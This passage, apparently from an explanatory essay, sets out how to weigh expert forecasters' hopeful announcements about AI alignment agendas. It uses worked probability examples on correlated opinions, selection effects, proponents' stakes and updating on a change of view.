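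Colleagues cause a similar problem. If five members of the expert's institute are hopeful, and each opinion has a ratio of 1.65, multiplying them takes 10% to 58%. If all five simply trust the expert's proof, they are worth one opinion between them and the estimate should be 15.5%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r, the average is as accurate as the average of

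n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

People who adjust their estimates toward other people's can make this worse. In Lewis's example, Beatrice hears Adam's 80% and raises her own estimate from 40% to 60%. If Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, then averages all three, he counts part of Adam's view twice, because it is also reflected in Beatrice's number. He gets 60%, whereas the average of the original estimates is 53%. Lewis suggests that people publish the number they would give on their own evidence and keep a separate one that also accounts for everyone else's. A listener comparing several researchers' estimates should find out which kind each has given.

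The news also leaves out researchers who did not become hopeful. Suppose 50 researchers each spend a year on a different agenda. Each has a 10% chance of ending the year very hopeful if alignment is hard, and a 20% chance if it is tractable. Even if alignment is hard, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will be very hopeful, so an interview with one such researcher is almost no evidence that it is tractable. A survey of all 50 would be much more informative. Finding ten very hopeful researchers would be evidence for the tractable case by about 9 to 1. Five hopeful interviews in a row would look encouraging, but if only those five of the 50 were very hopeful, the survey would favour the hard case by about 6 to 1.

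Choosing the experts in advance avoids this, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it named five alignment researchers in its question about falling risk estimates. Selection can also favour pessimism. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people with high risk estimates may be more drawn to forecasting, and that a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community. Someone in that community who becomes more hopeful is less likely to be telling colleagues what they want to hear, but may still have become famous only because the change of mind was unusual.

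### Inside knowledge and a stake in the answer

The person who knows an agenda best usually has the most to gain from it. Suppose an expert with no stake would announce hope 60% of the time if the agenda works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so an announcement raises a listener's estimate that the agenda works from 10% to 40%. Suppose a proponent has the same knowledge but also finds a reason for hope in half the cases where the disinterested expert would have stayed silent. The proponent then announces hope 80% of the time if the agenda works and 55% if it doesn't. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the announcement raises the listener's estimate from 10% to only 14%.

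With these numbers, the proponent's stake in the agenda cancels most of the value of their inside knowledge, but the announcement still raises the estimate slightly. It would lower the estimate only if proponents were more likely to make such announcements about agendas that fail than about agendas that succeed. A proponent is less likely than a neutral expert to stay silent, but silence from either would lower the estimate equally, from 10% to about 5%.

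A proponent's admissions that hurt their own case therefore deserve more weight than their praise for it. Bengio said that retraining an existing model with his method, the cheap option, would lose the mathematical guarantee. He had little to gain from saying so, so the statement can be taken more or less at face value. How far to trust him also depends on the subject. He knows more than almost anyone about his proof, but no more than many others about whether rival companies will use the result. Where researchers' over-optimism has been measured, it is worst for predictions about timing. A rival who had tried and failed to break the proof would be a more credible source on it than either Bengio or a neutral expert who had only skimmed it.

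### What a change of view adds

Suppose a respected expert lowers their risk estimate from 20% to 10%, and the listener's own estimate is 5%. Averaging the expert's new figure with the listener's would give 7.5%, so the listener would become more worried on hearing good news. This is a mistake because the listener already knew about the 20% estimate and had decided how much weight to give it, so only the change is new information.

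The expert's odds fell from 1:4 to 1:9, which is a factor of 4/9. A listener who accepts that the expert's new evidence was that strong can apply the same factor to their own odds, which takes 5% to 2.3%, or 50% to 31%. Listeners at 5% and 50% would still disagree, but both would move in the right direction. A listener who trusts the evidence half as much can use the square root of the factor, 2/3, which takes 5% to 3.4%.

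A listener who changes their estimate by the same factor as an expert assumes that the expert's change came from evidence the listener lacked. The expert may instead have corrected an old mistake or noticed something the listener already knew. The same factor also won't apply if the two worry about different risks. An expert worried mainly about loss of control may have good reason to halve their estimate, while a listener worried mainly about misuse has almost no reason to halve theirs.

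Changes of opinion are more informative when somebody records them for a whole group, including people who aren't hopeful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly where the experts had started, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Because the comparison used the same people both times, it also counted the 11% whose ratings fell by more than a point. Asking alignment researchers every few months about the same list of agendas would show whether as many lose hope as gain it.
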